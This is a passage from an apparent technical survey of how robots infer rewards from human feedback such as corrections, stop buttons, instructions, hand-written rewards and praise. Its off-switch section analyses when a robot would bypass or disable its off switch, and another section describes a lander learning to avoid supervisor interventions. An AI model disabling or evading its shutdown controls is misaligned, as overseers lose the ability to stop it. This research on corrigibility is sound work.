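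Jeon and colleagues treat an improvement as a comparison between only the old path and the new one. Suppose the robot in the rug example has halted, and its owner moves it onto AROUND. If the robot interpreted this as a demonstration, its belief that the rug matters would rise to 0.731, because the owner passed up OVER. If it interpreted the move as an improvement, its belief would stay at 0.5, because AROUND beats HALT whether or not the rug matters. The second interpretation is safer if the owner wanted to get the robot moving and never looked for the best route.

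*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot can learn from small improvements to its path. If the user closes, on average, at least a fixed fraction f of the gap in reward between the robot's path and the best one, the average regret over T rounds has an upper bound proportional to 1 / (f√T). Feedback that falls short of this condition adds a term to the bound. A user who closes a tenth of the gap each time may therefore need 100 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as one who always supplies the best path.

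The evaluation covered 35 household tasks and 16 grocery-checkout tasks, using expert ratings of 3,400 trajectories. The method ranked trajectories much better than a rival that treated every improved trajectory as an optimal demonstration. The rival accumulated contradictory examples because an improved trajectory from one round could be worse than the one supplied in the next.

Jain and colleagues use the same learning rule as the one for pushes, which adds the difference in features between the new path and the old. Losey and colleagues point out that the two methods are the same when the new path moves only one waypoint of the old one. The choice sets differ in theory, but the approximation for pushes replaces the sum over all pushes with a term for the robot's current path. In practice, the two methods differ mainly in whether the learner spreads the change along the path.

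Comparing whole paths can waste information. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections that 120 people gave to a robot arm during pick-and-place tasks. The models learned a value function from comparisons, using a normal curve in place of the exponential, and then inferred where the person wanted the object to go. They measured error with KL divergence, which is zero when the inferred distribution of goals matches the target. Comparing the whole new path with the whole old one, once per correction, gave an error of 0.70. Comparing the paths at 30 matching points reduced it to 0.07.

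The motion before the correction was informative too. One model assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in. Its error in inferring the goal was 0.16, and its predictions of the time left until the intervention were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 and 1.18 seconds for the models that used only what came after the intervention. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used these values to control a robot.

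Even the assumption that the new path is better than the old one can fail. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent.

### Correcting something the robot has no feature for

Suppose a person turns a robot's hand to keep a cup upright, but the robot's reward function includes only the distance to the table. The movement probably changes that distance a little. A robot that treats every correction as evidence about its reward function will then adjust the weight on distance, and the person will have to undo the change.

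*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates β from each correction, instead of fixing it, to detect when the person cares about something outside the learner's set of reward functions. When that happens, even a careful correction looks careless under every reward function in the set, so the estimated β is low. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so they fix the overall size of the weights when comparing values of β across reward functions.

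For pushes, they measure how much effort the person seems to have wasted. Let u be the actual push, u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k the number of dimensions in which the person can push. The estimate is

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

For example, suppose height is a robot's only feature, there are two directions of push, λ = 1, and sideways force has no effect on height. If someone pushes down with force 1 and sideways with force 0.1, the wasted squared force is 0.01, so β is 100. If the two forces are swapped, the wasted squared force is 1, so β is 1. The robot converts its estimate of β into a probability that its features can explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The lower that probability, the smaller its update, which falls almost to zero for a push its features can't explain.

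In a first study, 12 people each made single corrections to the cup's angle or to its distance from the table or the person. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Corrections aimed at a feature the robot lacked still noticeably changed the features it had, so an ordinary learner would have learned incorrectly from them.

A second study with 12 participants compared estimating β with keeping it fixed while the robot was learning. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly lowered regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning when β was estimated, but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood their wishes did not differ significantly. This is consistent with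 how the method works, since it prevents wrong updates but does not teach the robot the missing feature.

A low β can also occur when the robot has the right feature. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate keeping a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best motion by that measure was to drop straight to the table and stay there. Individual demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the goal clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

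The opposite error occurs when a person's input happens to match a feature the robot already has. Some participants who moved a cup away from their body also kept it away from a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. More varied demonstrations reduced its confidence.

Once a robot has detected a gap in its features, it needs a way to fill it. Ngui and colleagues build on a 2021 method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person teaches a new feature by moving the robot's arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak. For a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along each movement, and the robot can add this feature to its reward function.

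## Stop commands, and the decision not to give one

From a push, a robot can learn which way someone wanted it to move. An off button gives it only one bit: the person pressed it or did not. Jeon and colleagues treat that bit as a comparison between ξ_off, in which the robot stops and stays put for the rest of the task, and ξ_R, the path it was about to complete. The probability of a stop is then

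P(off | r) = exp(β · R(ξ_off)) / [exp(β · R(ξ_off)) + exp(β · R(ξ_R))].

### The off-switch game

The idea comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which uses a one-shot game to examine when a robot has reason to leave its off switch working. The robot has one possible action and is unsure how much it is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off, and switching it off is worth 0.

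Suppose going OVER the rug is equally likely to be worth −1 or 2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.5. If the robot waits for the owner to decide whether to stop it, the expected value depends on how rational the owner is. A perfectly rational owner would stop only the bad crossing, so waiting is worth 1. An owner with β = 1 sometimes stops the good crossing and sometimes allows the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.75. If the owner presses the off switch at random, waiting is worth only 0.25, and the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch.

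The robot gains from waiting only if it is uncertain about the reward and the human's decision depends on that reward. A lightning strike that switches the robot off, for example, carries no information about what anyone wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain. It leaves repeated interactions for later work.

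Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the robot's incentives, while Jeon and colleagues used the same human choice to infer a reward. They also extended it to longer tasks by replacing the single action with a planned path. The robot in the game tells the human its plan and waits for an answer, a helpful feature that the extension drops. During a longer task the robot keeps moving, and the person may not know where it is going.

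### Pressing and not pressing

Let the robot head OVER the rug, and let the owner decide before it gets there, so that "off" grounds to HALT.

| Owner's choice | Probability if the rug matters | Probability if it does not | Belief that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses "off" | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.860 |
| Does nothing | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.234 |

The stop is stronger evidence than picking AROUND over OVER, which raised the belief to 0.766. An owner who doesn't care about the rug loses 2 by stopping the robot but only 1 by choosing AROUND, so mistaken stops are rarer than mistaken choices of AROUND. Averaged over stopping and not stopping, the button gives the learner 0.30 bits, the same as the comparison, and about two fifths of that comes from the times when the owner does nothing.

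A stop reveals less about how bad the plan was. Jeon and colleagues write that a robot switched off in a panic should infer that its plan had a "tragically low reward", but their formula supports a weaker conclusion. With β = 1, the owner stops a crossing worth −1 about 73 percent of the time and a crossing worth −100 almost always, so a press favours −100 over −1 by only 1.37 to 1.

A stop is also limited in that it can only constrain the weights of features found along the path the robot was on, as Larian and colleagues prove. If the route AROUND passes a sleeping cat, stops on the route OVER will never reveal whether the owner minds the robot passing it. Of the four kinds of feedback they study, stops left the largest set of possible rewards, both with five pieces of feedback and with an unlimited number. Yet in a grid world with lava, stops led to lower regret than comparisons when a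 simulated teacher gave feedback at random. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, the most important thing to learn about, whereas two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

### What a halted robot is worth

All these figures depend on a halted robot being worth 0. Suppose it is worth −1 whether or not the rug matters, perhaps because it blocks a doorway. An owner who cares about the rug now stops the robot half the time, since OVER is also worth −1 to that owner, and an owner who doesn't care stops it 4.7 percent of the time. Pressing stop now raises the belief that the rug matters to 0.913, and not pressing it lowers the belief only to 0.344. The change in reward is the same under both hypotheses, but it affects the inference because it applies only to halting and not to OVER.

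Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* that forcing a running humanoid robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way, so "off" should not always mean standing still for such machines. Their stopping controller succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated trials that started from varied human movements. Failures were more common at speeds of 2 to 3 metres per second. They also triggered stops near the riskiest moment of each of 59 recorded motions, and the motions that their system rated most dangerous ended in failure in all 30 trials.

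The framework can handle this by grounding "off" to a probability distribution over standing and falling. If a fall is worth −2 and stopping at speed causes a fall half the time, the expected reward of "off" is −1, as in the doorway example. The learner then needs the probability that the robot will fall, and what the person pressing the button believed that probability to be.

### Choosing the moment to stop

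People often press stop late, and the standing-still grounding works badly when they do. We can show this by dividing the crossing into five moments: one at the start, three on the rug and one at the goal. Reaching the goal is worth 2, and each moment on the rug subtracts 1 if the rug matters. OVER is then worth −1 if the rug matters and 2 if it doesn't, as before.

Suppose the owner presses the button when the robot is already on the rug. The learner assumes that the robot will stay there for all the remaining moments, which gives a total reward of −4 if the rug matters, versus −1 for driving on. Under that assumption, someone who cared about the rug would have let the robot finish, so the learner lowers its probability that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.285. But a real owner would probably press the button to save the rug and then pick the robot up.

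Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use a different model. The person sees the robot's planned path and chooses the moment t at which the run ends. The choice grounds to the path up to t, with nothing after it:

P(t | r) = exp(β · R(ξ₀:ₜ)) / Σ exp(β · R(ξ₀:ₖ)),

where the sum runs over every time step k from 0 to the end of the plan. Letting the robot finish is the last of these options.

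This changes both the grounding and the choice set. In the middle column below, only the grounding changes, so the path ends with the press but the options are still "off" and doing nothing. Larian and colleagues define a stop as standing still, but their proof uses this version. Each figure is the belief, after a press, that the rug matters.

| Moment of the press | "Off" or nothing, robot stands still | "Off" or nothing, path ends | Any stopping time, path ends |
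|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rug | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.856 |
| First moment on the rug | 0.285 | 0.807 | 0.686 |
| Second moment on the rug | 0.285 | 0.693 | 0.445 |
| Third moment on the rug | 0.285 | 0.500 | 0.228 |

In the last column, a late press is evidence that the rug doesn't matter, because an owner who cared would have pressed earlier. This inference is reasonable if the owner knew the plan from the start. If they learned of it only when the wheels touched the rug, the middle column is more accurate.

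The stopping-time model does handle silence better, because it counts a whole run as one choice. If a robot took five steps towards the rug and the learner treated each step as a new decision not to press, it would count the owner's silence five times, although the owner made at most one decision. The learner's belief that the rug matters would fall to 0.003 before the robot arrived.

### When silence is misleading

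When the robot puts the probability that the rug matters at 0.5, its best route is AROUND. If it nevertheless goes OVER the rug and nobody stops it, that probability falls to 0.234. OVER then has an average reward of 1.30, compared with 1 for AROUND, so the robot prefers OVER from then on. After three such crossings, the probability is down to 0.028, even if the owner was at work the whole time.

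If a learner allows for the chance that the owner isn't paying attention, silence becomes weaker evidence, but a stop remains as strong. Suppose the owner is watching and within reach of the button half the time, regardless of whether the rug matters. Silence then has a probability of 0.634 if the rug matters and 0.940 if it doesn't, so the belief that the rug matters falls only to 0.403 and the robot still prefers AROUND. After a press, the belief stays at 0.860, because a press shows that the owner was there.

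The effort of pressing the button has a similar effect. If it lowers the owner's reward by 1, the numbers are the same as for a halted robot worth −1. After silence, the belief is 0.344, just high enough for the robot to keep going around.

The owner may also be watching closely but expect the wrong path. If they think the robot is about to turn and go AROUND, they are choosing between AROUND and HALT, and neither option's reward depends on whether the rug matters. Silence or a press then gives no information about the rug, but a learner that assumes the owner foresaw OVER will update on either.

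People also differ in how long they wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a robot exploring an area and explained their decisions afterwards. Novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as the robot standing still, and one admitted they could have stepped in sooner. An experienced operator deliberately gave the robot time to explore. A delay can therefore come from not noticing a problem or from expecting the robot to solve it.

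### Learning from non-intervention

Several methods learn from when a supervisor leaves a robot alone, mostly where the supervisor can take over the controls rather than only stop the robot. When the supervisor can do either, the choice between them is also evidence. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues label everything the robot does without interruption as good enough, except for the last stretch before a takeover, which they label as bad. This allows for slow reactions, although they assume in their model that the expert takes over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region. Their method learned to avoid collisions in a driving task from about a minute of expert control.

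Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the reasons for silence more directly. In their model, the probability that a person intervenes is

Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of intervening. The expected value depends on what the person thinks the robot will do, which the learner estimates with a neural network. A person may therefore stay silent because the robot is doing well, because they did not foresee a mistake, or because intervening takes too much effort.

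In a study with ten people and a robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole, this model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural classifier or a rule that always predicted no intervention. Participants had watched three runs of the robot's initial policy, so they had some idea of what it would do. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their method assumes people predict the robot's behavior accurately, and that it ignores how people watch events unfold before deciding whether to intervene.

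Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that the robot's recent history affects when people intervene. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for about 200,000 time steps in all. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. Interventions differed in that the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. This is a problem for any learner that treats silence as approval of the latest action, since people let individual mistakes pass.

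In Teegavarapu and colleagues' alternative, a person intervenes with one probability when recent progress falls below a threshold and with another when it doesn't. Simulated people who followed this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. The threshold and the period over which progress is measured were tuned on human data, and the participants were taking over the controls, so the rule may not carry over to a plain off button.

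Even an attentive supervisor may object to only some kinds of bad behaviour. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it only for descending too fast near the ground. A method that just minimised interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never land. Avoiding stops is enough to find the best policy if the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, but when the supervisor stops only one kind of mistake, almost any behaviour without that mistake avoids stops.

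The choice formula avoids part of this problem. Halting a hovering lander grounds to more hovering, so stopping it and not stopping it have the same reward, and silence is no evidence that hovering is good. But the formula doesn't supply the missing goal. Pronovost and colleagues get the goal from the robot's earlier policy by penalising both interventions and departures from that policy. They prove that the new policy needs no more interventions than the earlier one, and the lander landed in their tests. The method relies on the earlier policy containing useful information about the task.

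### Stop buttons without reward inference

A learner can also use a stop button without modelling the person's choice. An anonymous reviewer of Jeon and colleagues' paper pointed to work on "big red button" problems, in which an agent already receives rewards as it acts. Runs that someone cuts short earn less than runs that continue, so the agent learns to avoid whatever leads to a press. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) also starts with a known reward signal and uses the button to reset the robot during training. An automatic trigger learned from the states an expert visits can replace the supervisor.

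The off-switch game illustrates a risk of learning from lost reward. An agent that treats a press of the off switch only as the end of its reward can get more reward by behaving well, but also by disabling the switch. If it instead treats the press as evidence about what the reward is, it has a reason to keep the switch working, as long as it is still uncertain about the reward and the person presses for good reasons often enough.

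## Instructions, hand-written rewards, praise and punishment

Every kind of feedback covered so far either is a trajectory or directly changes one. Instructions, hand-written reward functions and praise are words and numbers, so what the learner infers from them depends heavily on the grounding.

### Grounding an instruction

An instruction usually permits several trajectories. "Avoid the rug", for example, permits both AROUND and HALT. Write G(u) for the set of trajectories consistent with an utterance u. Jeon and colleagues ground u to the uniform distribution over G(u), which makes every consistent trajectory equally likely. Their choice set contains all the instructions that the learner considers possible for the task. The probability of an utterance is then

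P(u | r) = exp(β · mean of R over G(u)) / Σ exp(β · mean of R over G(u′)),

where the sum runs over every utterance u′ in the choice set.

Suppose the owner in the rug example has three things they could say.

| Utterance | Permits | Probability if the rug matters | Probability if it does not | Belief that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid the rug" | AROUND, HALT | 0.547 | 0.140 | 0.796 |
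| "Cross the rug" | OVER | 0.122 | 0.629 | 0.162 |
| "Do as you like" | All three | 0.331 | 0.231 | 0.589 |

"Avoid the rug" has an expected reward of 0.5 whether or not the rug matters, so all the evidence comes from the instruction the owner didn't give. An owner who doesn't care about the rug would probably have said "cross the rug", which is worth 2 to them.

### Why unsaid alternatives matter

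If the robot took "avoid the rug" literally, it would rule out OVER but have no reason to prefer AROUND to HALT. In a similar example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by not moving at all, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic because it uses the context and what else the speaker could have said, as well as the literal meaning.

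Suppose, for example, that the learner is unsure whether the owner cares about the rug or wants the robot to stay where it is. If the owner wants it to stay, HALT is worth 1 and both crossings are worth −1. If the owner's only options were "avoid the rug" and "cross the rug", hearing "avoid the rug" would raise the probability that they care about the rug from 0.5 to only 0.528. If the choice set also included "stay where you are", the same instruction would raise it to 0.691, because an owner who wanted the robot to stay put would probably have said so.

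Cognitive scientists model such inferences with the rational speech act framework. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, illustrates it with the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". There are four cookies, and the listener initially thinks Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number of them from zero to four.

1. An imaginary literal listener who hears "some" rules out zero and gives each number from one to four a probability of 0.25.
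2. The speaker chooses among "none", "some" and "all", preferring words that would lead the literal listener to the truth. If Alex ate all four, "all" would do so with probability 1 and "some" with probability 0.25. A speaker with a rationality coefficient of 1 therefore says "all" 80 percent of the time and "some" 20 percent.
3. The real listener applies Bayes' rule to this model of the speaker. After hearing "some", they give a probability of only 0.06 to Alex having eaten all four.

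Jeon and colleagues state that their treatment of language is equivalent to this framework. Both model the speaker as choosing noisily from a set of utterances and then work backwards from the choice, but they assume the speaker has different aims. In the basic model described in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016), the speaker wants to inform. The value of an utterance is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth, so a false utterance has a value of minus infinity and the speaker never uses it. In the table above, by contrast, an owner who cares about the rug says "cross the rug" 12 percent of the time. Goodman and Frank allow for speakers with other aims, such as being kind, so the equivalence holds if the speaker's aim is reward.

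Both models also need a list of possible utterances, and ordinary language sets no limit on its length. If the owner could also say "stay off the rug", the belief after hearing "avoid the rug" would fall from 0.796 to 0.742, even though the two phrases mean the same thing. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) uses a language model to propose alternatives a speaker might naturally have used. This avoids writing the list by hand, but the conclusions then depend on the language model's proposals.

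### Objections to the uniform distribution

An anonymous reviewer asked Jeon and colleagues why an instruction has to ground to a uniform distribution over trajectories. "Prefer to avoid water", for example, suggests giving some trajectories more weight than others, as common sense would for many instructions. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that other distributions are possible. They already build some common sense into their grid-world illustration, where "avoid the rug" grounds only to paths that reach the goal.

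The choice of distribution can reverse what the robot learns. In the rug example, "do as you like" raises the belief that the rug matters to 0.589, the opposite of what most people would mean. This happens because, under the uniform distribution, the phrase means "pick a path at random". An owner who doesn't care about the rug gets an expected reward of 1 from a random path but 2 from "cross the rug", so they have reason to give the specific instruction. If the owner knows that the robot takes the shortest route when left to itself, "do as you like" grounds to OVER, and the belief falls to 0.255.

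### Information in the wording

With any grounding to trajectories, two utterances that pick out the same trajectories have the same probability under every reward function, so the learner ignores which one the person used. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* that this discards useful information. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" may refer to the same flight, but asking for "the JetBlue flight" suggests that the person cares about the airline.

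Lin and colleagues tested this with a flight-booking game. They gave one player a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features, such as price and number of stops. That player described the best of three flights to a partner. The partner then tried to choose the best flight from new sets and could ask for another description. Both players earned points for correct choices. The researchers collected 2,568 utterances from 813 games and used the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation.

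Their model assumes that speakers partly try to get the right flight booked and partly describe their preferences. The researchers compared it with versions that assumed only one of these aims. After each utterance, every model used the preferences it had inferred to pick the best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model learns from | Correct choices |
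|---|---|
| The flight the words refer to | 52.8% |
| The preferences the words describe | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

The model that learned only from the flight is closest to the grounding that Jeon and colleagues use, and it did worst. It was handicapped by the component that identified the speaker's intended flight, which was right only 74 percent of the time. The game also rewarded players for helping their partner with later choices, so they had more reason to describe general preferences than someone booking a single flight would.

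The choice formula can handle some of this if an utterance grounds to the listener's later behaviour as well as to the immediate action. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, developed such a model, in which the speaker tries to maximise the listener's reward over H decisions. An utterance is worth

(1/H) · reward now + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in later decisions.

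When H = 1, the best utterance is usually an instruction, such as which mushroom to pick. When H is larger, it is usually a description, such as how valuable spotted mushrooms are, because the listener can reuse it.

In an experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 99 people advised imaginary tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more, as the model predicts. The researchers then measured how well listeners would choose in future patches. A literal listener earned an average reward of 0.79, while one that inferred both the speaker's preferences and their value of H earned 0.94.

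However, the participants were more truthful than a pure reward maximiser. The model predicts that speakers will exaggerate when this improves the listener's choices, for instance by saying a feature is worth 2 points when it is worth 1. People regularly gave the true value even when exaggerating would have led to a higher reward. They seem to also care about informing the listener, as the basic rational speech act model assumes.

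*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions without modelling the speaker's choice of words. It applies the choice formula to demonstrations and uses a language model to identify which parts of the scene the accompanying instruction makes relevant. Training then penalises the reward function for responding to anything else. If an instruction is vague, such as "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. In tests with a robot arm, the method performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that combined language and demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

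### Hand-written reward functions

A designer who writes a reward function is choosing from all the reward functions they could have written. The idea of treating the chosen function as evidence comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which compares this to pragmatic interpretation, with the designer as the speaker.

Write r for the true reward function and p for the one the designer wrote, known as a proxy reward. The proxy grounds to the trajectories that the robot would take in the training environments if it pursued p. Let R(p) be the expected true reward of those trajectories. The probability that the designer writes p is then

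P(p | r) = exp(β · R(p)) / Σ exp(β · R(p′)),

where the sum runs over every proxy p′ that the designer could have written. The formula assumes that designers choose a proxy for the behaviour it produces in training, so it gives no reason to trust the proxy anywhere else.

Suppose a designer tests the robot in a room without a rug and writes a reward function that favours short paths and doesn't mention rugs. A penalty for rugs would have made no difference in that room. The learner's belief that the rug matters therefore stays at 0.5, and in a room with a rug the robot goes AROUND, whereas a robot that took the reward function literally would go OVER.

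Now suppose the training room did have a rug, and the designer could have written a proxy with a rug penalty, which leads to AROUND, or one without it, which leads to OVER. Writing the proxy without the penalty is then equivalent to picking OVER in a comparison with AROUND, and the belief that the rug matters falls to 0.140. The designer wrote the same reward function in both cases, but it supports a different inference because the training room was different.

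Computing the denominator is hard because the learner must plan the robot's behaviour separately for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other treats the behaviour that the proxy produces in training as if the designer had demonstrated it, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Here β, which represents trust in the designer, acts as the number of demonstrations.

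The original test used a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps also had lava in 5 percent of their cells. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava. In the simplest version, the robot could detect lava, but the proxy reward gave no reliable value for it. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one of them identified as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell.

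Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimised the proxy directly. This was true even without a lava detector, because many reward functions that penalise lava fitted the training behaviour as well as the proxy did. All methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

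The robot's caution also came from how it planned. A robot that averages over the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, could still go through lava if the possible penalties and bonuses for lava cancelled out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior. This requires a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward function doesn't affect choices but can change which reward function looks worst. Measuring rewards relative to the average behaviour in training worked best in their tests.

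A robot that plans for the worst case by avoiding everything unfamiliar also misses unexpected benefits, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The researchers generated the proxies themselves, partly at random, so the test shows that the inference works when its assumptions about the designer hold, but not that real designers make mistakes of this kind.

### Praise and punishment

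The simplest way to use praise and punishment is to treat them as the reward itself, with +1 for praise and −1 for punishment. A robot trained this way may learn to repeat a cycle of actions that earns praise without finishing the task. Jeon and colleagues started from a method that treats feedback as a label for whether an action was right, and changed it to account for people judging a robot against their expectations.

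In their version, praise grounds to the path the robot took, ξ_R, and punishment to the path the person expected, ξ_expected. The probability of praise is

P(+1 | r) = exp(β · R(ξ_R)) / [exp(β · R(ξ_R)) + exp(β · R(ξ_expected))].

This is the comparison formula, except that the robot never sees one of the options. If the robot goes AROUND, what it learns depends on what its owner expected it to do.

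| Path the owner expected | Belief that the rug matters, after praise | After punishment |
|---|---|---|
| OVER | 0.766 | 0.140 |
| HALT | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AROUND | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Praise is evidence about the rug only if the owner expected the robot to cross it. If the learner thinks the owner was equally likely to expect OVER or HALT, praise raises its belief to 0.617. If the robot does exactly what the owner expected, the formula makes praise and punishment equally likely, however good the path was.

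The evidence that people judge relative to expectations comes from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked through the green cells, alright dogs took a needlessly long detour and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

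The dog behaved as described in the first two rounds, but in the third every dog took the long detour. The researchers compared the ratings of its first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step if they had seen the dog do worse before, and to punish the same step if they had seen it do better. These results fit the formula if participants expected the dog to behave as it had before. But the formula then predicts equal praise and punishment for the alright dog, whose behaviour hadn't changed, whereas participants clearly punished it. Perhaps they expected it to have improved after two rounds of training. Changing ξ_expected can account for that, but the learner then has to know how much improvement the person expected.

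MacGlashan and colleagues explain their results with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is again the value of an action, but V is now the average value of the robot's current behaviour in that state, so an action earns praise if it is better than what the robot usually does. In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, the odds of praise depend on the difference in reward between the actual and expected paths, which plays the same role if people expect the robot's usual behaviour. The two accounts differ once the robot has learned the task. In the first, the advantage (Q − V) is then zero, so people should stop giving feedback. This matches earlier observations that trainers give less feedback over time, although tiredness may also explain the decline. In the second, people choose between praise and punishment at random, because the choice set contains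 only those two options. Adding silence as an option would help, but the learner would then need a grounding for silence too.

MacGlashan and colleagues also built COACH, a learning method based on the advantage account. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER, an older method that treats feedback as a fixed score for each action, learned only the three simplest. In one test, many quick rewards taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball. A later, single reward for staying still lowered its estimate of that action's value, and it drove off. COACH avoids this problem because any praise makes an action more likely. Its success supports the idea that feedback is relative. But COACH changes the robot's behaviour directly, without inferring a reward function, so the result doesn't test the grounding that Jeon and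 colleagues propose.

People's expectations can also shift during training. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people first reward an agent for trying and later want it to make progress towards the goal. In its longer tasks, people did not clearly give similar numerical scores to similar behaviour. That could also be ordinary noise, but if people's expectations have risen, a learner that assumes they are fixed would misread the feedback.

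## The state of the world as evidence of past choices

A robot can also learn from choices it never saw. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that people have usually lived in a room for some time before a robot arrives, so they have already arranged it to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a goal that people can reach along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet shows no sign of being walked on, people must have avoided it, and the robot should probably avoid it too.

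The state of the world is most useful as evidence of wishes that people forget to mention. Someone who sends a robot to a door rarely adds that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes how a person who walks into a room containing an elaborate house of cards immediately takes care not to knock it down, without being told.

### Adding up the possible pasts

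Shah and colleagues treat the state of the room as the end of a demonstration that the robot missed. They assume that a person, Alice, acted for T steps before the robot arrived. For each candidate reward function r, the robot works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the room as it is if r were her reward function.

1. It computes how likely Alice is to take each action in each state, using the soft values of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
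2. It takes one possible past and multiplies together the probabilities of its starting state, of each action and of each action's result.
3. It does the same for every other past that ends in the observed state s, and adds up the results.

In symbols,

P(s | r) = Σ P(ξ | r),

where the sum runs over every past ξ of length T that ends in s.

Suppose the owner in the rug example chose once among the same three options, with the same rewards, before the robot arrived, and that going OVER leaves marks. The robot finds a clean rug, so the owner either went AROUND or stayed put. The combined probability of these two options is 0.910 if the rug matters and 0.335 if it does not, which raises the robot's belief that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.731. Watching the owner do either one would have given the same figure, because neither option's reward depends on whether the rug matters.

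In a larger world, the learner can't list every past, so it keeps running totals for each state and step, as it can for demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then look for the most probable reward weights. For each past, they compute how the weights should change to make that past more likely, as if Alice had demonstrated it. They average these changes, counting each past in proportion to its probability given the observed state. They also tried sampling from the full posterior, but this was slower and noisier in early experiments.

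### Tests in small grid worlds

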